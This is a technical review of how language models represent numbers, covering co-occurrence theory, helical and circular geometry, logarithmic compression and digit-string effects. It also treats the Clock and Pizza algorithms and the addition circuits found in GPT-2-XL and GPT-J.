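Suppose the co-occurrence of two numbers from 0 to 99 depends only on their difference, through an exponential kernel. The centre of the range is 49.5, and one unit of $x$ is about 50 numbers. With σ = 1, the kernel falls to 37% of its starting value for numbers 50 apart. With σ = 10, it falls only to 82% for numbers 100 apart. The table gives each wave's period and its variance relative to that of the slowest wave.

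| Wave | Period, σ = 1 | Variance, σ = 1 | Period, σ = 10 | Variance, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 155 | 1 | 193 | 1 |
| Second | 96 | 0.43 | 100 | 0.27 |
| Third | 64 | 0.20 | 66 | 0.12 |
| Fourth | 49 | 0.12 | 50 | 0.07 |
| Wave of period 10 | 10 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.003 |

The slowest wave is easy to mistake for a magnitude direction. With σ = 1, its wavenumber is about 2.03, so it rises through the middle of the range and turns back at 0.77 of the distance from the centre to either end, near 11 and 88. With σ = 10, its wavenumber is about 1.63 and it turns back at 0.96 of that distance, near 1 and 98. Its correlation with the number itself is 0.98 for σ = 1 and 0.99 for σ = 10. The nearly linear first component that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J could therefore be a wave. Checking the ends of the range would help to decide, since a wave, unlike a line, flattens or turns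 back there.

This kind of text can't produce a line that continues indefinitely. If inner products equal the entries of $M^\star$, the squared distance between two numbers is $2C(0) - 2C(d)$. Every entry lies between −2 and 2, so the squared distance can never exceed 8, whereas on an endless line it would grow without limit. The exact helix and the co-occurrence theory therefore differ in the magnitude direction, although they can look almost the same over a range of 100 numbers.

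The second wave gives a reason to doubt that the helix's component of period 100 comes from base 10. The wave's period is close to the length of the range, so it would be close to 50 if the range were 0 to 49. In the helix formula, the line and the sine of period 100 can together closely approximate the slowest wave, and the cosine of period 100 can approximate the second. The helix would therefore fit the numbers from 0 to 99 well even if base 10 had nothing to do with the slow components. Fitting several ranges would test this in a model whose vectors don't jump at 100. The fitted period would stay at 100 if it were genuine, but would grow with the range if it were an effect of the ends.

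The exponential kernel fails to explain the circle of period 10. When σ = 1, a wave of that period has about half a percent of the slowest wave's variance, and waves of slightly longer or shorter period have nearly as much. The theory predicts that variance falls steadily as the period shortens, with no peak at period 10, 5 or 2.

The assumption of translation symmetry may also be wrong for small numbers. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) found that, in two language models, the distance between any two numbers from 1 to 9 and their ratio each fit the similarity of their vectors almost perfectly. If ratio matters, 8 and 9 are more alike than 1 and 2, even though both pairs differ by 1. A kernel that depended only on ratio would have translation symmetry on a logarithmic scale instead.

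### Two sources of a period of ten

A peak at period 10 could arise without breaking translation symmetry. Suppose numbers tend to occur with others that are 10, 20 or 30 away, whatever their last digits, so that the association between 23 and 33 is as strong as that between 20 and 30. The kernel then has bumps at multiples of ten. By the formula for inner products on a helix, a circle of radius $r$ and period 10 contributes $r^2\cos(2\pi d/10)$, so adding a term of this form to the kernel adds such a circle to the embeddings. For σ = 1, adding even $0.1\cos(2\pi d/10)$ to a kernel equal to 1 at $d = 0$ gives the waves of period 10 about 50 times as much variance as before. Narrow bumps would also add waves of periods 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. The published spectra don't have a peak at 3⅓, so the kernel would need a particular shape, perhaps with smaller bumps at differences of 5 or 2.

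Round numbers may instead be special, so that 20 and 30 appear together unusually often but 23 and 33 don't. Shifting both numbers by one then changes their entry in $M^\star$, while shifting both by ten doesn't, so only the symmetry under shifts by ten remains.

If we ignore the ends of the range, we can choose eigenvectors so that a shift by ten only changes their phase by a fixed amount. Each one is then a wave times a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. This is Bloch's theorem, which physicists use for electrons in a crystal, where the atoms create the repeating pattern. If the wave has frequency $f$, the product can also contain the frequencies $1/10 - f$ and $1/10 + f$, and similar pairs around 2/10, 3/10 and so on. A very slow wave can therefore produce power close to period 10 and its harmonics.

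Both kinds of text can put peaks in the same places, but the principal components differ. If the kernel is bumpy, each component is essentially a single wave and all the number vectors have the same length. If round numbers are special, one component can combine a slow rise with a jump at every tenth number, and the vectors for round numbers can be longer or shorter than the rest.

The simplest round-number explanation is too weak to account for how probes recover last digits almost perfectly from the embeddings of large models. If only multiples of ten stood out, the repeating pattern would be the same for the other nine last digits, and a probe could not use it to distinguish 43 from 47. If multiples of five and even numbers also stood out, numbers ending in 3 and 7 would still share a pattern. So either the kernel has bumps or every last digit has its own pattern of co-occurrence.

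Counts from text could separate the two possibilities. One could compute $M^\star$ for 20 and 30, 21 and 31, and so on up to 29 and 39, do the same for other pairs ten apart, and compare the results with pairs that differ by 9 or 11. If the kernel is bumpy, the excess at a difference of ten should be the same for all ten last digits. If round numbers are special, it should be largest for pairs ending in 0. Comparing averages of $M^\star$ over shifts by one and over shifts by ten, on a separate sample of text, would measure how much of the symmetry is broken.

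$M^\star$ divides frequency out, so the greater frequency of round numbers doesn't by itself affect the vectors. If each number in the text were drawn at random, regardless of context, all numbers would have the same row in $M^\star$ and therefore the same vector, however common each was. The peaks that Fu and colleagues found after resampling the numbers must come from something outside this theory.

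Shared digits could produce both effects. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that models that turn whole texts into vectors often place numbers with shared digits or token fragments closer together than numbers of similar size. Two numbers share a units digit exactly when their difference is a multiple of ten, so this similarity adds a bump to the kernel at those differences. Whether two numbers share a tens digit depends on more than their difference. For example, 38 and 39 share one but 39 and 40 don't, though both pairs differ by 1. Similarity from shared tens digits is therefore preserved only when both numbers shift by a multiple of ten.

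Karkada and colleagues saw an effect of the first kind in Gemma 2 2B, which reads years digit by digit. Its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were unusually similar. They took each vector at the last token, the year's final digit, and attributed the similarity to the tokenizer. Bumps at multiples of ten in a model's vectors therefore don't have to come from bumps in the co-occurrence counts.

### Other groups, and why the integers are left out

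Storan and colleagues replace distance along a scale with an arbitrary finite group. They assume that for any two words exactly one element of the group takes the first to the second, and that $M^\star$ stays the same when the group moves both words of a pair together. From this they prove that every coordinate of the embeddings is a multiple of an entry in one of the group's irreducible matrix representations, the ones that don't split into smaller representations. The group determines the possible shapes, and the text determines their sizes. For Z/12 the shapes are circles. For the 24 major and minor chords, they are pairs of interleaved rings, with one ring for the major chords and one for the minor, and in Bach's chorales the largest pair follows the circle of fifths.

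The theorems also cover compact groups, which may be infinite but are bounded, such as the rotations of a sphere. Storan and colleagues used this case to reinterpret a large language model's internal map of 188 stars and constellations. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same matrix to categories, counting distance in steps through a tree rather than along a line or a circle.

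None of these symmetries is exact in real data. For the sky map, angular separation accounts for only 49% of the variation in the model's similarities, whereas averaging over the group accounted for 87% for the months and 82.2% for the chords. With exact symmetry, the two waves of the yearly circle would have equal eigenvalues, but for the months they are 2.17 and 1.59, which stretches the circle into an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide. Still, after Storan and colleagues rotated the predicted positions to match the embeddings, the average cosine similarity between them was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

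Some of the error comes from the word "may" rather than from the calendar. It occurs about six times as often as other months' names, mostly as a verb. Keeping only the uses that looked like dates raised the similarity from 0.90 to 0.96. Small samples also distort the counts, and averaging over an approximate symmetry can help. When Storan and colleagues predicted chord embeddings for held-out chorales, counts from 12 chorales averaged over the chord group worked as well as counts from about 50 without averaging. With much more data, the unaveraged counts did slightly better.

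Storan and colleagues note that their theorems apply only to families of words whose statistics are at least approximately symmetric, and many families' statistics won't be. They also note that the proofs concern word embeddings, so applying the theorems to a language model's activations relies on experience.

A further difficulty with numbers is that the integers form an infinite group that isn't compact, because shifts by one can be repeated without limit. The proofs average over the whole group with equal weights, but equal weights on all the integers can't add up to 1. A compact group also yields a discrete list of eigenvectors, from which training can select those with the largest eigenvalues. The infinite line has no such list, because waves of every frequency keep their form under $M^\star$ and each has infinite length.

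Restricting the range to 0–99 makes the set of numbers finite, but translations no longer form a group, because adding 1 to 99 leaves the range. Making 99 wrap around to 0 would restore a group, but 99 would then have to occur with 0 as often as with 98. Finite groups, and compact groups more generally, can produce circles but not the magnitude direction of an exact helix.

Proposition 3 relies on a special property of the exponential kernel, not on a group. A simple differential equation undoes the kernel's effect, and the solutions of that equation are sines and cosines. Other kernels on a range with ends require their own calculation, although the ends have little effect on waves much shorter than the range. The result for the open number line is therefore less general than the result for months.

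### Ripples in a count of characters

Ripples also appear in the representation of a quantity that the model's input never states. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires keeping track of how many characters the current line contains.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's early activations for each count from 1 to 150. A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the averages don't lie along a single magnitude direction. They follow a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three principal components, and it takes six components to capture 95% of their variance. Replacing only the part of the activation in this six-dimensional space changed where the model broke the line.

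The linear probe's success is unsurprising, because Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can recover position from the slow waves alone, even on a scale that wraps around. This works because sines of increasing frequency can add up to a straight slope. With the 20 slowest waves, the squared error is at most about 6% of the variation in position. A probe for magnitude can therefore succeed even if no single direction tracks magnitude.

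Gurnee and colleagues attribute the ripples to a shortage of dimensions. With 150 dimensions, a model could make each count similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all the others. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the slow waves and drops the fast ones, so similarity falls below zero as the distance between counts grows and then rises again, which they call ringing. They found this pattern in the model and reproduced it in a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attract their neighbours and repel the rest.

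The mathematics is the same as in the co-occurrence theory, but the desired similarities don't come from counts of word pairs. Ripples in number vectors are weak evidence that co-occurrence shaped the vectors, because any process that makes nearby numbers similar and has few dimensions available could produce ripples too.

There is also no evident reason for the model to represent the character count with period 10, since it counts characters without being given the total in decimal digits. Early in the network, the probes are typically off by 5 characters, which is half a turn on a circle of period 10, so such a circle could carry little reliable information there.

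The curve has an approximate translation symmetry. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that shift the curve along itself, matching each count with a slightly larger line width to detect that the line is nearly full. The symmetry is imperfect because the model's detectors for particular counts respond to wider ranges as the count grows. Ideal waves don't include this stretching, yet they explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

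## How far are measured number representations from a perfect helix?

On a perfect helix, consecutive numbers are evenly spaced along its length. But several studies have found that models represent large written numbers with less resolution than small ones, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with character counts.

### Is the line linear or logarithmic?

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 and Mistral models as they processed addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the correct values from the first layer onwards, and probes with an extra nonlinear layer did no better. The probes predicted $\log_2 x$ rather than $x$, so "linearly" in the title means that a linear probe can recover the value, not that the numbers are evenly spaced. At every layer, fewer than half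 of the predictions fell within 1% of the correct number.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) argue that the spacing is logarithmic. They had six models repeat numbers from 1 to 20 and numbers close to 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, and took the vector just before each answer. They reduced these vectors to one dimension and compared the steps between successive powers of ten. Their scaling index is the factor by which these steps grow. On a linear scale, the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times the step from 100 to 1,000, so the index is 10. On a logarithmic scale, the steps are equal, so the index is 1. An index below 1 means even stronger compression.

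They found the single dimension with PCA and, separately, with partial least squares (PLS), which picks a direction that varies with the number itself. The table gives the results at each method's best layer. An order score of 1 means the numbers are in perfect order.

| Model | Order, PCA | Scaling index, PCA | Scaling index, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
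| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The measured scale depends more on the method than on the model. Mistral's scale is logarithmic by PCA and roughly linear by PLS, although the PLS figure is very uncertain (±8.28). These results can both be right, because a vector with thousands of coordinates can contain one direction that varies with the logarithm of the number and another that varies with the number itself. The logarithmic result from PCA describes the largest variation in the vectors, but not everything a later layer could read.

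A control experiment also raises doubts about whether the PCA line tracks magnitude at all. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random letter strings matched in length to the numbers. In Pythia, the letter strings had an order score of 0.89 and an index of 0.53, almost the same as the numbers. String length alone can therefore produce an ordered, compressed line, at least in some models.

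*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) avoids choosing a direction by comparing distances between whole vectors. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each in five simple sentences. For each of the 325 pairs of numbers, it tested whether the distance between the vectors followed the difference between the numbers or the difference between their logarithms. The logarithmic difference fit better at all 16 of the later layers in both models. In Llama's best layers, it explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14–32% for the plain difference. After separating the contributions of logarithmic difference and digit count, the paper found that the logarithmic difference explained several times as much.

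The paper presents this as reconciling logarithmic geometry with the success of linear probes, since the curve is smooth enough for them to recover values from it. That is reasonable, but there was less to reconcile than the paper suggests. It describes Zhu and colleagues as finding that linear targets worked best, but their probes predicted logarithms.

The choice of numbers also favours a smooth scale. Every number above 15 in the set is a multiple of ten, and all multiples of ten share one position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. These circles therefore add nothing to the distances between the 16 multiples of ten in the set of 26 numbers. The plan was to search for periodic structure only if the smooth scales fitted badly, and they didn't, so the search never took place. Mistral reads one digit at a time, so its vectors for those 16 numbers all come from a final "0". The results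 are good evidence against an evenly spaced line between 1 and 1,000, but they hardly test the circles.

The paper links the compression to how often numbers occur. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of an integer $n$ fell roughly as $n^{-0.77}$. If a model spaces numbers in proportion to their frequency, frequencies that fall exactly as $1/n$ would produce a logarithmic scale. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has trained a model on text with a different distribution of numbers to see whether the scale changes.

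### The scale decides which group acts

Adding 1 moves every number by the same amount on a linear scale, but on a logarithmic scale it moves 1 by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and 99 by only 0.01. Multiplying by a fixed number moves every number by the same amount on a logarithmic scale, so the moves from 3 to 6 and from 50 to 100 both have length $\log 2$.

A logarithmic number line is not a case of broken symmetry, because no smaller group of shifts preserves it. Shifting by ten distorts the line just as shifting by one does. Over a short range of large numbers, the line is approximately symmetric under addition, since the distance between consecutive numbers shrinks by only about 8% from 90 to 99. From 1 to 10 it shrinks by 85%, and the approximation fails.

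A stretched space can't explain the unequal steps either. A single matrix with a constant vector can make each step shorter than the last by the same proportion, such as 2%. On a logarithmic line, however, the second step is 42% shorter than the first, while the fiftieth is only 2% shorter than the forty-ninth.

Multiplication is an exact symmetry of the logarithmic line, but only a partial one for the numbers on it, because halving 7 doesn't give a whole number and doubling 600 gives a number that Llama 3 doesn't represent as a single token. The circles don't share this symmetry. On the circle of period 10, doubling moves 2 forward by 72 degrees and 5 by 180 degrees. It also sends 1 and 6 to the same point, because 2 and 12 have the same last digit, so it can't be undone. If the line is logarithmic and the circles are regular, then addition moves only the circles evenly, and multiplication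 only the line.

### Numbers as strings

Models also treat numbers as strings of digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the difference between the numbers' logarithms, scaled to level off for large differences, and with edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1, while the edit distance between 199 and 200 is 3.

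Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together 73%. These shares changed with context. When numbers were written in the form str(100), which marks text in programming, edit distance's share rose to 31% and logarithmic distance's share fell to 41%. Writing them as int(100), which marks an integer, reduced edit distance's share to 16%.

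Marjieh and colleagues also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors at the end of the prompt, because ratings only measure the model's answers. The output of a probe trained to predict logarithmic distance had a correlation of 0.92 with that distance on a larger set of pairs, but it also had a correlation of 0.39 with edit distance. Since Llama's tokens for these numbers don't show their digits, the model must have learned the spellings from text.

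The mixture can cause errors. Marjieh and colleagues asked models to choose between test tubes with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million when 785 was needed. The right choice is 791, which is closer in value, but 685 shares more digits with 785. On problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47% and 0.4%.

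Spelling breaks translation symmetry. Suppose all numbers are written with three digits, using leading zeros, and similarity depends on how many digits match. Then 199 and 200 match in no places, but 200 and 201 match in two, so shifting a pair by one can change its similarity. Shifting by ten can too, because 095 and 105 match in one place but 105 and 115 match in two. Shifting by a multiple of 100 changes both hundreds digits equally and leaves the other digits alone, so as long as the numbers stay below 1,000, these shifts preserve every match and form the remaining symmetry group.

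Digit matching also has a symmetry that ordinary addition lacks. Adding 1 to the units digit of every number without carrying, so that 199 becomes 190, preserves which digits match. Shifts like this form a group made of three copies of Z/10, one for each digit.

### Changes of task and notation

The helix formula has one fixed matrix $C$, which sets the directions of the line and circles. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) tests whether such directions stay the same from task to task. It covers the numbers 1 to 9 in four models, using sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, parity, primality and order. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The most similar tasks, naming the next number and naming the previous one, overlapped by 36–42%.

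Across tasks, the arrangement of the numbers changed much less than the directions it occupied. After the researchers shifted, rotated and uniformly rescaled the vectors for one task to match those for another, the average mismatch was about 0.010, where 0 is a perfect match. Shuffling the numbers raised the mismatch to between 0.077 and 0.273. The models therefore seem to keep nearly the same shape but place it in a different part of the space for each task.

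Rotating a helix preserves its symmetry, so the changes between tasks don't break translation symmetry within any one task. The matrix $C$ does have to change with the task, however. The evidence for this covers only nine numbers, less than one full turn of the period-10 circle, so we can't tell from it whether a repeating pattern persists when the task changes.

Parity and primality also have their own directions. In the parity sentences, the direction from odd to even numbers was 88.8 degrees from the magnitude direction, close to the right angle between the period-2 component and the line in an ideal helix. In the primality sentences, the direction separating primes from composites was 68.8 degrees from the magnitude direction. Primality has no fixed period, so no finite set of circles can represent it for all whole numbers.

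Notation changes the vectors as well. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes to predict the logarithm of numbers written in ordinary notation, such as 580, or scientific notation, such as $5.7 \times 10^2$. In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both notations had an $R^2$ above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3%. A probe trained only on ordinary notation had an $R^2$ of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an $R^2$ of 0.34 on ordinary notation. On numbers in scientific papers, the median error was about 19%.

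The probe trained on both notations found a magnitude direction that works for both, so the poor transfer doesn't show that they have separate magnitude directions. With so many coordinates, many directions fit one notation well, and most of them fail on the other. Magnitude is therefore approximately independent of notation along some directions but not all.

The models often failed to use this shared information. A linear classifier identified the larger of two numbers from the vectors in more than 90% of cases. When Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which number was larger, the models were right only 50–70% of the time if the numbers were in different notations, but made no errors if both were in the same notation.

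### Where the single tokens end

Shift symmetry in the embeddings is at best partial, because it can cover only numbers that have their own token. Dutulescu and colleagues note that Llama 3 and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one to three digits, while Qwen and early Llama models use single-digit tokens. With single-digit tokens, the only numbers in the embedding table are the digits 0 to 9. A circle of period 10 through these points goes round only once, so any repetition over larger numbers has to arise in later layers.

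Llama 3 splits 1000 into the tokens 100 and 0, so the last token starts from the same embedding as the number 0. Information about the earlier tokens has to reach the last token through attention, and much of it does. When Štefánik and colleagues probed the last token of long numbers, they recovered the token immediately before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy was close to zero for the fifth token back.

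Zhu and colleagues tested how Mistral-7B uses such numbers by giving it problems such as 5678 + 1234 and replacing the vector at one digit with the vector from the same place in 9999. Replacing the vector at the 7 changed the answer from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number had become 5698. Their probes could recover the value of all the digits so far from the vector at each position, so the inserted vector also contained information about the value 999. The model seems to take only one digit from each position, because using 999 would have turned the first number into 9998.

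For such numbers, adding one does not always change the digits in the same way. Going from 5678 to 5679 changes one digit, while going from 5999 to 6000 changes all four, so the symmetry under shifts by one is broken. Adding 1000 to a four-digit number below 9000, however, always changes only the first digit. GPT-J's jump at 100 shows that the number of digits can matter even when every number is a single token.

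### How much does the helix leave out?

Kantamneni and Tegmark judged their helix mainly by its effect on the model's answers. This doesn't measure how much of a vector's variation the helix accounts for, because a small part of the vector may determine most of the answer.

Hong and colleagues compared OLMo-2-7B's representations of the numbers from 10 to 99 more directly with an ideal helix. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inner products within two sets of vectors and equals 1 if the sets differ only by a shift, a rotation and a uniform change of size. The fully trained model scored about 0.76. For comparison, adding random noise to the ideal helix lowers the score to 0.83 if the noise is half as large as the spread of each coordinate, and to 0.57 if it is as large as the spread.

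Unequal spread along the helix's coordinates, rather than noise, could account for the whole shortfall in the CKA score. The ideal helix in this comparison has the same spread along every coordinate, whereas in GPT-J the circles with longer periods are generally larger. The CKA formula gives a score of about 0.77 for a perfect helix with three times as much spread along its line and its period-100 circle as along its other circles. Such differences in spread don't disturb translation symmetry at all.

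Two experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that later layers depend on the imperfect shape as it is, but that its departures from the ideal helix don't help a model learn addition. When the researchers moved a model's number vectors at one layer onto the nearest fitted version of the ideal helix, addition accuracy never rose by more than 2 points, and the more capable models lost the most accuracy. In the other experiment, they took OLMo-2-7B partway through its training and trained it further on sums while pulling its number vectors towards a chosen shape. Accuracy on new sums reached 28.3% with the ideal helix as the target, 17.6% with the finished model's own geometry, and 18.0% with no target.

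No published study appears to have applied a single "add one" map to the vectors of the numbers themselves and measured how far each result is from the next number's vector. Serval measured a comparable error, but only for the days of the week. Juan and colleagues did the most similar study of numbers, but they took their vectors from the position where the model was about to write an answer, and they counted how often the map's result was nearest to the right number instead of measuring its distance from that number.

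The pattern of those errors would be as useful as their size. A logarithmic line would produce the largest errors among the smallest numbers and steadily smaller ones after that. If spelling matters, the errors should be larger whenever the last digit goes from 9 to 0, and larger still when the hundreds digit changes too. A helix that is regular within each digit length would fail only at the steps from 9 to 10 and from 99 to 100. Errors scattered evenly over all the numbers would suggest an approximate symmetry.

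## Do language models add numbers by rotating these circles?

If a model represents numbers as points on circles, it could add two of them by adding their angles. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) found small networks that seemed to do this. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) named the method the Clock, because people use it to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

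### Adding angles takes multiplication

For 37 + 28, the Clock adds two angles on each circle of the helix:

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 28 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 100.8° | 234° | ends in 65 |

But the model's vectors contain cosines and sines, not angles. To get the cosine and sine of a sum, it needs the identities

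$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

On the circle of period 10, 37 lies at (−0.31, −0.95) and 28 at (0.31, −0.95). The angle-addition identities combine these into (−1, 0), the point at 180 degrees. Multiplying the rotation matrices for 7 and 8 involves the same calculations, so the Clock uses the matrix representation of Z/10.

Adding the two vectors gives (0, −1.90), which points to the wrong angle, 270 degrees. Along the magnitude direction, the positions 37 and 28 add directly to 65. Addition is therefore linear on the line but not on the circles, where the network has to multiply components of one number's vector by components of the other's.

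Attention can compute products, because it multiplies one token's vector by a weight that depends on other tokens. An MLP has to approximate them, for example by using the identity $xy = \tfrac14[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2]$, which turns a product into a difference of squares. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A few of these can approximate a square with straight segments. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs such a network by hand. Eight ReLU neurons match $z^2$ to within 1/49 between −1 and 1.

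The last step of the Clock compares the result with each candidate answer $c$ by computing $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/T)$, which is largest when $c$ and $a+b$ have the same residue mod $T$. This step needs no further products of inputs, because the candidates' cosines and sines are fixed numbers in the network's weights. Each candidate's score is the sum of these values over several periods $T$.

### Clocks and pizzas in small networks

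Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers mod 113, showing it 30% of the possible pairs. It memorised those pairs early on and learned to solve the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Addition mod 113 wraps around, so circles suit it perfectly.

The trained network used five frequencies, with periods between about 2.2 and 8.1. For each, Nanda and colleagues found two directions in the MLP's output that closely followed the cosine and sine of the summed angle, accounting for 93–98% of the variation. A weighted sum of the five comparison terms explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, but removing everything else cut the error measure it was trained to minimise by 70%. This strongly suggests that the network relied on those five frequencies to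 produce its answers.

Zhong and colleagues then showed that a network can have the same circles and use a different method. They trained transformers to add mod 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which simply adds the two numbers' vectors and so can't multiply them. The constant-attention networks learned what they called the Pizza algorithm, which works with the average of the two vectors:

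$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi(a-b)}{T}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{\pi(a+b)}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{\pi(a+b)}{T}\right).$$

The average of the two digits' points lies inside the circle, in the direction of half the summed angle or directly opposite. For last digits 7 and 8 it points to 270 degrees, and for 2 and 3 it points to 90 degrees. Both sums end in 5, and doubling either angle gives 180 degrees. All pairs whose sums end in the same digit have averages on one line through the centre, so the network has to identify that line. An absolute value is enough for this, and ReLU neurons can compute one easily.

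The Pizza has a blind spot. If two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their average is at the centre, whatever their sum. On a circle of period 10 this would happen with 2 and 7, and with 3 and 8, although one pair adds up to 9 and the other to 11. More generally, the score for candidate $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi(a-b)}{T}\right)\right|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}\right),$$

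which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers.

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the methods apart. When they kept only one circle of a constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula explained 75%. This network answered 32.8% of problems correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles. On the number helix, the circle of period 5 could compensate for the circle of period 10 in the same way, since 2 and 7 are opposite on the circle of period 10 but coincide on the circle of period 5.

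Later work disputes how different the two methods are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as Zhong and colleagues' original Clock and Pizza networks. They grouped neurons by frequency and looked at each group's inputs. In both kinds of network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as averages of two points on a circle do. In a true Clock, the points would have lain only on a circle. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not arise in practice.

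This finding contradicts Nanda and colleagues less than it seems to. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the neurons' inputs, while Nanda and colleagues found the cosines and sines of the summed angle in the outputs. The network can add vectors before the nonlinear step and still produce products after it. The finding is good evidence that the MLP does most of the multiplying in these networks and that attention does fairly little.

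### Approximate size and exact residues in GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues gave the first account of this kind for a pretrained language model, GPT-2-XL, which they trained further on addition. Their example is "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the vectors from earlier layers, to see what the model would have answered at each stage. Between layers 20 and 30, its answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the correct one.

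Zhou and colleagues also looked at what each layer adds to the logits. Some layers raise the scores of numbers near the answer, 108, which they call approximation. Others raise the scores of numbers with the right residue, which they call classification. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 has its strongest waves at periods 5 and 10.

To test whether the model depends on these waves, the researchers filtered them out of the layers' outputs. They counted waves with periods of about 10 or less as high-frequency and the rest as low-frequency. Without filtering, accuracy was 99.7%.

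| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High-frequency | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors match the two roles. Without low-frequency waves in the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100 but got the units digit right. Without high-frequency waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues infer that MLPs mainly approximate the answer, using low frequencies, and attention mainly performs modular addition, using high ones. The table supports the claim about MLPs better than the claim about attention. Accuracy falls to 78.4% when the high-frequency waves are removed from attention alone, but to 27.1% when they are removed from both kinds of layer. Removing them from the MLPs as well would do no further damage if MLPs had no role in finding residues, so MLPs can evidently do much of the modular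 addition when attention can't.

Attention also has to carry information about the two numbers to the position where the answer appears. Filtering attention's output may therefore remove the numbers' own periodic components before any addition happens. The experiment shows that the model needs high-frequency waves in attention, but it doesn't show that attention does the adding.

Zhou and colleagues examined the errors other models made. With four worked examples in the prompt, 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, compared with 73% for Phi-2, a smaller open model. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the figure was 100%. A model could make such errors if it computed residues exactly but magnitude imprecisely, or if it represented numbers digit by digit.

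### The circuit in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds two numbers below 100 with the Clock algorithm. They propose that attention copies the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, MLPs combine them into a helix for $a+b$, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

Their main evidence comes from the vector at the last token, where the answer has to appear. They patched in a helix computed from the correct sum and measured how much of the right answer's score it restored. At some layers this nine-term formula restored more of it than the first 27 principal components of the model's own vectors, which is impressive because PCA had three times as many dimensions.

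To find out which parts of the model build this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured two effects for each component. The total effect is how much patching the component changes the answer's logit. The direct effect is the part of that change that doesn't pass through later layers. A component with a large total effect and a small direct effect influences the answer mainly through later layers.

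GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 attention heads, and each head moves information independently. Patching 20 of the 448 heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, attend to the two numbers and copy their helices to the last token. Five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, pass the finished helix for $a+b$ to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both.

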